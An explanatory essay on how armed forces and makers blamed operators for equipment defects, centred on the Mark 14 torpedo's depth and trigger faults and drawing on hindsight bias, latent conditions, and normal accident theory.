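# Blaming operators for defects in rushed military equipment

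## What it means to blame an operator for an equipment defect

When military equipment fails in use, someone has to decide whether the operator or the equipment was at fault. More than once in the last century, armed forces and their suppliers blamed the operators and later learned that the equipment was wholly or largely at fault. The best-known case began in the first month of the Pacific war. On 24 December 1941 the captain of the American submarine *Sargo* fired twelve torpedoes at four ships and hit nothing, even though the set-up for the last four torpedoes was textbook. Other captains soon had the same experience. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy department that designed and supplied the torpedoes, first blamed the captains, according to *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017). It reasoned that the men must have missed because the torpedo had passed its peacetime tests.

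The captains joked bitterly that the Bureau regarded a dud (a torpedo that hits and does not explode) as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own history of the war, records the joke but describes the complaint as only partly fair. The torpedo, the Mark 14, turned out to have three main defects: it ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger often went off early, and its contact trigger tended to jam when it struck a ship squarely. The last repair came 21 months after Pearl Harbor, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011).

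### Operators, errors and defects

An *operator* is anyone who uses, maintains or assembles the equipment. This includes a submarine crew, a pilot and a rifleman, but also the welder who joins a ship's plates and the person who gives instructions to an AI system.

An *operator error* is something an operator did or didn't do that contributed to a failure. A tired man who pulls the wrong one of two identical levers has made an operator error, whether or not he deserves blame for it.

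A *design defect* is a flaw in the equipment as specified, so every copy has the flaw, however well the factory builds the equipment or the crew handles it. An example is a firing mechanism that tends to jam in every torpedo of a type, most often when the shot is well aimed. A cracked casting in one torpedo is not a design defect, because it affects only that torpedo.

*Misattribution* means blaming the operator when the evidence points wholly or mainly to the equipment, or blaming the equipment when it points to the operator. *Torpedoes*, the Bureau's history, notes that some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their shots, while others with the same equipment in the same theater hit with fewer than 10 percent. It suggests that some plain misses were recorded as mechanical failures. Cox, who has little sympathy for the Bureau, grants that some of the captains the Navy relieved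 of command really were incompetent or timid. Bad shooting and defective torpedoes can occur on the same patrol, so the question is usually how much each contributed.

### Cause, blame and liability

Inquiries often confuse what caused a failure with who deserves blame for it and who is legally liable for it. The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose an army issues a new field stove whose fuel valve opens clockwise, although every other valve its cooks have handled closes clockwise. A cook trying to shut the stove off turns the valve clockwise and burns down the mess tent. Four other cooks have already made the same mistake that year, and a supply officer filed their reports without acting on them. The purchase contract requires the maker to pay for any fire that starts in the stove, whoever is at fault.

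The cook and the backward valve together caused the fire, but the valve was the main cause, since one cook after another makes the same mistake with it. Most of the blame belongs to the officer, who knew about the valve and did nothing. The maker pays for the tent, even if its engineers followed the army's drawings exactly. A change in the facts can alter the answer about cause, blame or payment without altering the other two. If the clause were removed from the contract, somebody else might have to pay, but the valve would be no safer. If the cook was drunk, he deserves some blame, but the valve is still the main cause of the fire.

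Real cases also raise different questions about the equipment and its operator. On that first patrol, *Sargo*'s captain ordered his crew to disable the magnetic trigger on his torpedoes, and according to a history from the Naval Submarine League, he got into considerable difficulty for it. He was right about the trigger, and the Pacific Fleet came to agree eighteen months later. Whether a captain should switch off part of his weapon on his own authority is a separate question, and the trigger was defective regardless of the answer.

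Agreement about the cause of a defect does not settle what happens to the people responsible. According to the League's history, German torpedoes early in the war had almost the same defects as the American ones, and Grand Admiral Raeder sent four senior officers before a court-martial, which convicted them. In *Culpable Negligence*, published in American Heritage, a submarine officer is still angry that the United States did nothing similar.

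### Two routes to untested equipment

People usually blame wartime haste for untested equipment, and sometimes they are right. During the war, the Bureau of Ordnance gave production of its destroyer torpedo, the Mark 15, to a new plant at Forest Park, Illinois, which finished its first torpedoes in 1943. Because cadmium was scarce, the plant plated the insides of the air flasks and water compartments with zinc. The zinc corroded and the deposits clogged the water strainers, leading to many complaints of erratic runs and dead engines. The Bureau had to recall torpedoes in the middle of the war and strip out the zinc. The welded cargo ships of the same years, and later the M16 rifle, were also rushed to their operators.

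Nobody rushed the Mark 14. The Bureau began work on its magnetic trigger in 1922, and in May 1926 a torpedo fitted with it sank a submarine hulk. According to *Torpedoes*, the first shot sank it, while Matthews counts two live shots, one of which failed. The Bureau took the result as proof that the trigger worked and ran no more destructive tests of torpedoes with that trigger before the war.

Money was one reason to avoid tests that could destroy a torpedo. Each torpedo cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, when the whole Navy's annual budget was less than $350 million. The Naval Submarine League history remarks that only the fearless would risk destroying one in a test.

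Secrecy did at least as much harm. The Bureau kept the magnetic trigger from the fleet until 1941 and issued a dummy version in its place. Even after that, according to HistoryNet, only captains and torpedo officers had access to the device and its manual, although enlisted men had to service it. As a result, few people at sea knew enough about how the trigger should work to recognize a broken one.

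The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had developed the weapon. After a year and a half of war, Admiral Blandy, then the Bureau's chief, told the station that it could and should have done much of its current work years earlier, even on peacetime funds.

Only some of these cases involved rushed equipment, and the difference affects where an investigator should look for the cause of a defect. The investigator should look at recent changes if the equipment was rushed, such as a substitute metal, a new supplier or an untrained workforce, and should look for tests that were never run if the defect appeared after a long peace.

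### The main cases

| Case | Whom officials or critics blamed | What investigators later found | First reports to accepted diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo: running depth | Captains and torpedo crews | It ran about 10 feet deeper than set | 7 months (December 1941 to August 1942), or 4 years from a complaint in 1938 |
| Mark 14 torpedo: magnetic trigger | Captains and torpedo crews | It often fired before reaching the target | 10 or 11 months (August 1942 to June or July 1943) |
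| Mark 14 torpedo: contact trigger | Captains and torpedo crews | It jammed on square hits at high speed | About 20 months (early 1942 to September 1943) |
| Welded merchant ships | Welders, as untrained | Steel that turned brittle in the cold, and cracks that began at notches in the structure | About 3 years (winter of 1942–43 to 1946) |
| Wartime cockpits | Pilots who raised the wheels instead of the flaps after landing | Look-alike controls, side by side | Hard to date; psychologists were at work on it by 1943 and published their main survey in 1947 |
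| M16 rifle in Vietnam | Riflemen, for not cleaning it | A change of gunpowder, and a chamber without chrome plating | More than a year (1966 to October 1967) |
| RAF Chinook helicopter, Mull of Kintyre, 1994 | The two dead pilots, for gross negligence | No established cause; the government set the finding aside | None; the finding stood for 16 years (1995 to 2011) |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Sources disagree on the month in which Admiral Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic trigger. Cox and the Naval Submarine League give 24 June 1943, while *Torpedoes* and HistoryNet give 24 July. That difference matters less than the fact that an order to stop using a device is not a diagnosis, and that the Bureau still believed in the trigger's principle after the fleet had given up on it. Submarines based in Australia kept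 their triggers switched on until at least December.

The end date for the ships is more certain. The Ship Structure Committee, the American body that oversaw research into the fractures, wrote that later casualties gave no reason to change the conclusions an official board reported in 1946. Laboratory work on the broken plates still continued, and *Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) was only the first progress report.

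### When blame causes the delay

Most of these rows show both blame and a long delay, but that alone doesn't prove that blame caused the delay. Some defects are hard to find, and some are rare. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which takes the shipbuilder's side, cites the board's count of 25 complete fractures among 4,694 wartime merchant vessels. Evidence about such rare failures accumulates slowly, whether or not anyone is blaming the welders.

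To say that blame caused a delay, one must show either that an official decided the operator was at fault and therefore dropped an inquiry that would have exposed the defect, or that operators who expected blame withheld evidence that would have exposed it. The inquiry must also have been feasible at the time, and the rival explanations together must not account for the whole delay.

The Mark 14 case meets much of this standard. In 1938 a destroyer command off Coronado, California, found that half its practice torpedoes did not run properly. Many surfaced with mud on their noses, evidently after reaching the bottom in 90 feet of water. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, and he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud. The Bureau still trusted Newport's procedures after the incident, and the depth error went undetected for three more years.

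Something similar happened in January 1942, when a Bureau team went to Pearl Harbor to investigate the first wartime complaints. Matthews quotes a staff officer who recalled that the team's expert put the crews through drills and once turned a gyroscope backwards, apparently as a trap, which the officer caught. The expert pointed out no fault in the crews' procedures, yet his report put all the blame on them, and the team did no further testing of the torpedo. This account comes from the memory of one aggrieved officer, but it describes what one would expect if the team were using blame as a substitute for testing.

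The Bureau did keep testing. Newport ran new trials that February and March and found the torpedo running four feet too deep, less than half the true error. According to HistoryNet, the Bureau reasoned that four feet would hardly matter against a large ship and that inexperienced crews must be causing the failures. The Bureau's mistake began with a bad measurement, and it then blamed crews for the failures that the measurement could not explain. In June Admiral Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in western Australia, measured the error much more accurately in two days using a fishing net, which the Navy could have bought in January.

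There is better evidence that operators withheld information. The submarine officer in American Heritage recalls that captains learned to set their torpedoes shallower than orders allowed. They traded settings over drinks but left them out of their patrol reports, because admitting to them would have brought censure. Others secretly disabled the magnetic trigger and, according to Cox, overstated the size of their targets to justify the extra torpedoes. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that when the Bureau first blamed the commanders, the complaints stopped for a while. This reinforced the Bureau's confidence, much of which came from favorable statistics based on the reports of men who had reason to shade them.

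However, some real difficulties had nothing to do with blame. Each defect hid the next, since a torpedo that passes well below a ship doesn't test its contact trigger. Torpedoes were too scarce to use freely in trials. The weapon was also complicated. *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a Montana State University study, describes the torpedo and its trigger as a highly technical, high-risk invention. The German comparison might have helped to separate the effects of blame from those of the other difficulties, but accounts of it conflict. The officer in American Heritage says the Germans fixed their torpedoes in a few weeks, while HistoryNet says they switched off their magnetic triggers only "by mid-1941", well over a year into their war.

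Blame probably added some months to the delay over running depth. Its effect on the delay over the contact trigger is harder to judge. Other defects hid the trigger fault only in combat, and dropping a warhead on a steel plate would have shown it at any time. But the Bureau had proposed a stronger firing spring by late 1942, and its own historians say it was too busy with the other defects to see how serious the duds were. Overwork explains that failure about as well as contempt for the captains does.

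Four methods can help an investigator tell an operator's error from a design defect. The first is to test the equipment in the form and conditions in which people will use it, as Lockwood did. The second is to compare the parts that broke with the parts that held, which led metallurgists to suspect the steel in the ships more than the welders. The third is to compare operators, because when skilled and unskilled pilots make the same mistake with the same lever, the lever is more likely to be at fault. The fourth applies when equipment that used to work begins to fail, as the M16 did. The investigator can then list what changed just beforehand and test each change in turn.

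## Why investigations stop at the operator

None of these methods needs rare equipment, and Lockwood used only a net. Yet investigators have often stopped before trying any of them because they had found something the operator did wrong. Part of the reason is psychological and would affect even an honest investigator with nothing at stake. The rest is how people search for causes and what an organization stands to lose by finding one in its own work.

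### Judging with the outcome known

An investigator knows the outcome, which the operator did not know when acting. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much such knowledge changes a person's judgment. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to this work, he traces his interest partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how hindsight led people to blame the Navy commander, Kimmel, for missing warnings that many other signals had hidden at the time.

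Fischhoff reported three experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In the first, 367 students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group of students learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

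Students with no report gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkhas' chances at 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among students with no report. The estimate rose for all 24 reported outcomes, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reports also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students in one class rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

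In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. An investigator has much the same task when working out what a reasonable captain or pilot would have expected.

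FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. In one of the failures, a preregistered 2025 study, Seda and colleagues concluded that the original had low replicability. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues in 2021 repeated the second experiment, in which people try to set aside an outcome they know, with 890 participants.

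Even if the effect is as large as Fischhoff found, it explains only part of the problem. A ten-point rise in how likely the outcome seems makes an investigator harsher, but only about 2 percent of the students who were told an outcome came to think it had been certain. Hindsight also affects judgments of the people who develop and test equipment. The Bureau of Ordnance's failure to fire more torpedoes at hulks looks inexcusable today partly because we know what the tests would have shown. Something else must explain why the harsher judgment so often falls on the crew.

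### Where the search for causes stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so a search for them has no natural end. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error in industrial plants, argued that investigators work backward from an accident and stop when they reach something familiar that explains it well enough and that they know how to fix. An operator's mistake usually meets these conditions, because everyone has made mistakes, this one came just before the accident, and the organization can retrain or replace the person who made it. It is also hard to find out what caused a person's action. A metallurgist can examine a broken casting under a microscope, but investigators have no comparable way to learn why a pilot reached for one lever instead of another, particularly if the pilot is dead.

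The officer whom the Bureau sent to Coronado in 1938 did roughly what Rasmussen's rule predicts. He blamed rough handling, a familiar problem that could be fixed by making the crews take more care, even though the mud on the torpedoes pointed to a fault that nobody had seen before or knew how to fix.

An investigation can reasonably stop at a cause someone can act on. A squadron commander who has to send aircraft up tomorrow can't fix the procurement system first. But if the remedy fails, the investigation should be reopened, and often it isn't. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*, which draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, managers simply blamed worker error. By the time the law ended coupling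 by hand, managers had had thousands of chances to notice that blaming workers wasn't making them safer.

### Latent conditions

Investigators who look beyond the operator might find what James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, called latent failures. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) distinguishes these from active failures, which are errors and violations by people at the controls that do harm at once. Latent failures, which Reason later renamed latent conditions, are the work of designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. They can remain harmless for years until a local event triggers them.

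Reason pictures an organization as five layers. At the top are the senior people who set goals and divide up the money. Below them come the departments that carry out their plans, the conditions in which people work, the work itself, and the defenses that should catch mistakes. The effects of a bad decision change form as they pass down. A cut in the training budget, for example, leaves a crew that does not know its equipment, and someone then turns the wrong valve at a bad moment. In a well-defended system, a disaster happens only when several weaknesses coincide.

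The Mark 14's contact trigger fits this model, except that the crew contributed no active failure, because it was a well-aimed shot that exposed the weakness.

Reason cites a study by the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The institute classed 52 percent of the causes as human performance problems and 33 percent as design deficiencies. But most of the human performance problems were poor procedures, training or planning, and Reason concludes that operators initiated only about 8 percent of all the root causes.

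That 8 percent depends heavily on how the causes are classified. Reason does not show the calculation, but failures to follow procedures made up 16 percent of the human problems, and 16 percent of 52 percent is just over 8 percent. Counting lack of knowledge or training against the operators as well raises the figure to about 18 percent. When an operator doesn't know his equipment, the parties to an inquiry will disagree about whether he or his instructors failed. The percentage can't settle that disagreement because it already assumes an answer.

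Reason also acknowledged that his idea would fail if investigators could recognize latent failures only after a particular accident. To be useful, it needed warning signs that someone could check beforehand and that were associated with more accidents.

### When a bureau judges its own product

Somebody often gains when an investigation stops at the operator, though investigators might stop there anyway. The Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14 torpedo, tested it, and then ruled on complaints about it. If the crews were at fault, the Bureau had only to recommend more training, but if the torpedo was, it had to find the defect, modify its stock in the middle of a war, and admit that its tests had been inadequate. The sociologist Charles Perrow calls inquiries like this "interested" in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. He points out that an organization that can blame its operators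 needs only to replace them or train them better, and can leave the rest of the system alone.

An investigation can stop at the operator without anyone being dishonest. James Reason describes managers who put up "filters" against bad news. They blame a bad safety record on careless or incompetent operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety devices and good practices already in place. He also borrows a scale of responses from the sociologist Ron Westrum, which runs from denial through repair to reform. Disciplining or moving the offending operator counts as repair. It appeals partly because it looks like action, but it treats the problem as local.

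The Bureau had a reasonable case for suspecting the crew at the start. Its torpedo had passed its tests, and every navy has some bad shots. Suppose an official initially thinks the torpedo is ten times as likely to be sound as defective, and suppose a string of misses like *Sargo*'s is five times as likely with a defective torpedo as with a sound one. After one such report, the odds should still be two to one that the torpedo is sound. After a second report from another captain, they should be five to two that it is defective, provided the two crews did not share bad training. On numbers like these, suspecting the crew was sensible in December 1941 but hard to justify a few months later.

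Almost any patrol contains some mistake, so an official who explains each report separately and wants to find a mistake can do so every time. The reports then never add up to evidence against the torpedo.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory of accidents from a case in which investigators disagreed about the operators. In March 1979, over half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow reconstructs the accident in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

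The trouble probably began with a faulty valve that let water into a system for purifying the plant's feedwater. Someone had closed two other valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. A relief valve on the reactor then stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not its position.

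Emergency pumps came on to replace the lost water. No gauge directly showed the water level in the core, so the operators watched the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the pressure in the system. Its readings rose even as the core lost water. The operators knew that a full pressurizer could cause serious damage, so they cut the pumps back to about half. Without enough water, the core overheated. By then so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off.

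Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, said that only one piece of equipment had failed, that the plant had the means to cope with the failure, and that the accident happened because the operators did not follow correct procedures. The President's Commission on the accident criticized everyone, but the operators most of all. The Essex Corporation, a consultant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, disagreed and attributed the operators' errors to poor equipment design, information, emergency procedures and training.

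An earlier incident weakens the maker's case. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the same pumps for the same reason, luckily while the plant was running at about 9 percent of capacity. An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate urged the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. The company debated his memo for a year and a half and sent it out only after Three Mile Island. It hesitated because some of its experts feared that keeping the pumps on would overfill the pressurizer, the same fear that had led the operators to cut them back.

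### Normal accidents

Perrow attributed the accident to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so nobody can stop the process to think. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually take over an absent teacher's class. A nuclear plant has both properties, and sooner or later a few small failures will combine in a way its designers did not foresee and spread before anyone understands them.

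Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he uses "normal" to mean that the nature of the system makes such accidents inevitable, even though they are rare.

Official counts commonly attribute 60 to 80 percent of accidents to operators, but Perrow distrusted these figures. He argued that when operators face an interaction nobody yet understands, the right action becomes clear only afterward, and he called most of their mistakes in normal accidents "retrospective errors". The counts are also skewed because operators sometimes depart from procedure and succeed, but nobody records it, so investigators see only the departures that preceded an accident.

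Later changes to the emergency pump instructions support him. After Three Mile Island, plants received new instructions that favored keeping the pumps on. According to Perrow, these proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a few months later, and the experts revised them back toward the old ones.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins denies that even Three Mile Island was a normal accident. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in communicating information, an explanation that also fits a wide variety of other disasters. He adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

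The Davis-Besse memo is good evidence for Hopkins, and Perrow's earlier objection that such warnings stand out only in hindsight is not very convincing. In Perrow's favor, plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and a Babcock & Wilcox manager insisted that the memo had been a low priority, not lost. But the memo came from the company's own engineer and described something operators had already done. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately predicted much the same sequence in a report that reached the company eleven months before the accident. The memo's supporters also kept asking about it for months, so some people saw its importance without hindsight.

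In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins also objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its terms too loosely to show which accidents qualify, and offers little guidance for policy. Perrow concedes much of the first point in *Accidents, Normal*, where he says that the *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters were not system accidents, because people at several levels made large and avoidable mistakes.

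Researchers in a rival school, high-reliability theory, study organizations that do dangerous work but have very few accidents. Reason describes their research on American air traffic control, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear aircraft carriers. When a controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered around, watched for danger and silently pointed to it. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. But Perrow is not a neutral source, and a defender of high-reliability theory could reply that none of those incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

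Sagan also altered Perrow's theory, which he preferred, by giving more weight to the limits of human reasoning and to the interests of competing groups inside an organization. Hopkins complains that such additions replace the theory instead of extending it. In *Issues in safety science*, he treats the rival high-reliability theory as problematic too.

### Were the wartime failures normal accidents?

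Perrow contrasts system accidents with component failures, in which a part breaks and the consequences follow in an understandable way. Most of the wartime cases look like component failures. A torpedo is tightly coupled once it leaves the tube, because nobody can call it back. But any of the Mark 14's three defects could spoil a shot on its own, though together they confused the people trying to diagnose them. The pilot who raises the wheels instead of the flaps also sets off a short and obvious chain of events.

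The ships and the rifle come closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident, because each failure needed several conditions at once, but the same combination kept producing the same kind of failure. A system accident depends on a rare coincidence that an investigator may never see again, whereas the Mark 14 failed on one patrol after another. Someone can reproduce a failure in a test if it recurs under the same conditions, so the designer had a chance to find it before operators did. The Chinook crash can't be classed as either a system accident or a repeatable failure, because nobody established its cause.

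This makes the bureaus and makers look worse than Perrow's theory would. Nobody can prevent a true normal accident, but a few realistic tests would have exposed the Mark 14's defects. Perrow's account of blame fits these cases better than his theory of causes does. Among the reasons that organizations fail to prevent component failures, he lists pressure to produce and investigations by people with a stake in the result. Both applied to the Bureau of Ordnance, which judged its own torpedoes and was struggling to make enough of them.

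### Error as a symptom

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has turned ideas like these into advice for investigators. On what he calls the old view, human error is the cause of an accident, and the investigation ends when it is found. Investigators who give the error a technical label, such as "loss of situation awareness" or "procedural violation", are still taking the old view. On the new view, the error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so investigators start with it and ask how it relates to the person's tools, tasks and surroundings. Psychologists had already taken this view of the look-alike controls in wartime cockpits. In the case of the army stove with the backward valve, an investigator taking the new view would start with the cook's wrong turn and go on to examine how the valve's design contributed to it.

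Dekker's contrast is a good rule for investigators because it leads them to ask one more question, but it doesn't hold for every error. Some errors are not symptoms of any particular problem. At Three Mile Island, someone forgot to reopen two valves, and Perrow doubted that education or training would prevent such lapses. Staff testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected to find one or two out of position from time to time.

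### The case for holding operators responsible

Operators do make mistakes, and good ones make fewer. The best American submarine captains had much better records than the worst. Luck and generous reporting may explain some of that gap, but a defect in every torpedo can't, because it affected all the captains.

Training also matters. According to a National Academies text on hazardous industries, the competence of the operating crew is critical, and one lesson of Three Mile Island is to have better operators, because operator error contributed to an accident that nearly bankrupted the plant's owner. Perrow agrees that good training helps prevent accidents and limit their damage, but he denies that it can prevent them all. The high-reliability studies also support the value of training, but researchers chose those organizations for their good records, so it is hard to say how much of the record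 came from training.

Holding captains responsible also serves a practical purpose. On patrol, only the captain can decide when to fire, and a navy that excused every miss couldn't find out which captains were poor shots. Replacing a captain is also quicker than redesigning a torpedo, so it can make sense to try that first. If the misses continue under the new captain, that is some evidence of a fault in the torpedo, and it is a mistake for the navy to ignore it and keep replacing captains.

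An investigator who expects to find a design defect will usually find one, too. Reason himself says that all systems contain some latent failures, so an investigator can find them after any accident, including one caused by a reckless operator. Perrow notes that in ordinary inquiries, investigators blame the conditions they find at the plant, and nobody examines plants where the same conditions existed and nothing went wrong. His criticism applies to blaming confusing controls and weak management as much as to blaming careless crews. A commentary printed with the 2003 reprint of Fischhoff favors improving the system over hunting for individual errors in medical safety work, but warns that hindsight can mislead people who do either. One safeguard is to count how often the suspected condition occurs without a failure.

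Other critics worry that if every error is treated as a symptom, nobody is answerable for anything. Reason (2000) replies by calling for a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He argues that an organization needs such a line before people will report their mistakes. Drawing it is difficult because somebody usually has to do so after an accident, already knowing the outcome.

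American aviation has eased that problem by promising immunity in advance. In the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a reporting program that supposedly carried no punishment, but pilots and controllers did not support it. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and reports from air traffic control. Investigators learned that United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting program. The FAA then sponsored another program, which began in 1975 under NASA's supervision and guaranteed immunity except in extreme cases. According to *Normal Accidents*, this program drew more than 4,000 reports a year. The first program had also promised not to punish anyone, so the pilots' trust probably depended on who read the reports.

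## Testing the weapon as it is used: the Mark 14 torpedo

Operators' reports are of little use unless somebody checks them. The most direct check is a *service test*, a realistic trial like the one Lockwood ran with his net. For a torpedo, that means firing it with a full-weight warhead, at normal speed, from a submerged submarine at something solid. The U.S. Navy did almost no such testing of the Mark 14. According to Cox, it never fired a production torpedo at an actual target before the war. In its exercises, an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic trigger, and a torpedo passed if it ran under the ship.

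In the first weeks of fighting around Luzon, in the Philippines, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank only three ships, according to a count that Matthews cites. The Navy took until the autumn of 1943 to find out why the torpedoes were failing, partly because each defect concealed the next.

### Running depth

A torpedo finds its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises steadily with depth in still water. A mechanism moves the horizontal rudders until the pressure matches the setting. But the flow of water past a fast-moving torpedo changes the pressure on its surface. The pressure is highest at the nose, falls below the still-water value a little farther back, and dips again along the tapering tail. The Mark 14's designers had moved the depth gear to the tail, where it was close to the rudders and space was easier to find. The pressure there was too low, so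 the gear registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down.

The size of the error depends on speed. When moving water comes to a stop against a surface, its pressure rises by as much as the weight of a column of water of height

h = v² / 2g

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. At 46 knots, or 77.6 feet per second, h is about 94 feet. The Naval Submarine League history gives similar figures for the nose of a torpedo, 39 feet at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45. Elsewhere on the skin the error is roughly a fixed fraction of h. An error of only 11 percent of h at the tail was therefore enough to make a Mark 14 run ten feet too deep.

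Because the fraction stays the same, the error grows with the square of the speed. If the whole ten feet came from the flow, the error at the torpedo's low speed of 31.5 knots would be

10 × (31.5 / 46)² ≈ 4.7 feet

Captains seldom used the low speed, so they nearly always got the larger error.

The Newport station should have noticed this, since it logged the depth of each torpedo on its range before sending it to the fleet. But its depth recorder also measured pressure, and it sat in the practice head at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount. When a torpedo set for ten feet ran at twenty, both instruments registered ten. Checking the recorder in a tank didn't reveal the error, because it read correctly in still water. The agreement between the two instruments was weak evidence that the torpedo ran at the right depth, because both could be wrong for the same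 reason.

Other habits hid the error. Practice heads held liquid that the torpedo expelled at the end of its run, so that it would float and the Navy could recover it. These heads had once closely matched the warheads in weight, but the Bureau of Ordnance raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, and the heavier warheads made torpedoes run deeper. In fleet exercises, captains set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either, and according to *Torpedoes*, nobody considered how far under they went.

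Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which measure depth without relying on pressure. When the nets and the recorder gave different depths, Newport discounted the nets because a net never hangs quite straight in a current. That was a fair objection, but it didn't show that the recorder was right. The muddy torpedoes of 1938, which the Bureau's officer had blamed on poor maintenance and rough handling, were better evidence than either the nets or the recorder, because mud on a torpedo's nose showed that it had hit the bottom.

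In October 1941, the Bureau's torpedo station at Newport ran tests that suggested the Mark 14 ran four feet deeper than set, but it did not tell the submarine commands. The Bureau's team blamed the Pearl Harbor crews the following January and may not have known about the tests.

The Bureau could admit a fault once it had measured it. On 5 January 1942 it told the fleet that the older Mark 10 torpedo, in service since 1915, ran four feet deep, and captains compensated by setting it shallower. The Bureau ran further tests of the Mark 14 in February and March, and on 30 March its chief, Admiral Blandy, reported a four-foot error to the submarine commander at Pearl Harbor. The rest of the submarine force learned of it a month later.

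The Bureau believed that the heavier warhead caused the four-foot error. That may explain why Newport found less than half of the true error. If Newport was still relying on its recorder, it would have measured the error caused by the warhead but missed the error caused by the flow. Firing through a net at both speeds would have separated the two, because the flow error falls by more than half at the low speed and the weight error does not.

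Admiral Lockwood's men began their net firings at Frenchman's Bay, in Western Australia, on 20 June 1942. They filled the practice heads to match the weight of warheads. According to NavSource's *Tinosa (SS-283)*, a page in an amateur photo archive, torpedoes set to run at 10 feet went through the net at 25 feet. The depth error averaged 11 feet over the firings.

The Bureau replied that Lockwood had trimmed his torpedoes improperly, leaving their weight badly distributed. Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. Newport investigated again only after Admiral King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran ten feet deeper than set. Captains could correct for this at once by setting a shallower depth. The permanent repair moved the pressure opening to a flooded compartment in the middle of the torpedo, where the flow of water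 hardly affected it.

### The magnetic trigger

The Bureau had wanted a trigger that fired under a ship because battleships had thick protection along their sides and little underneath. By the 1930s American submarines were too slow to keep up with the new carriers and battleships, and their main job had become sinking merchant ships, for which an ordinary contact trigger was enough. Matthews criticizes the Navy for never revising the requirement. When war came, torpedoes were scarce, and the Navy told captains to rely on the magnetic trigger so they could use one torpedo per target.

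A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field. As a torpedo passed through the distortion, the change in the horizontal part of the field produced a voltage in a coil, which triggered a circuit that released the firing mechanism. How well this worked depended on where the ship was. Toward the magnetic poles, where the earth's field is steep, the horizontal part changes quickly, and the sharpest change comes almost directly below the keel. Toward the magnetic equator, where the field is nearly level, the change is more gradual and is sharpest farther from the keel. The field at Newport dips at about 60 degrees, which suited the trigger, but many American submarines fought much closer to the magnetic equator.

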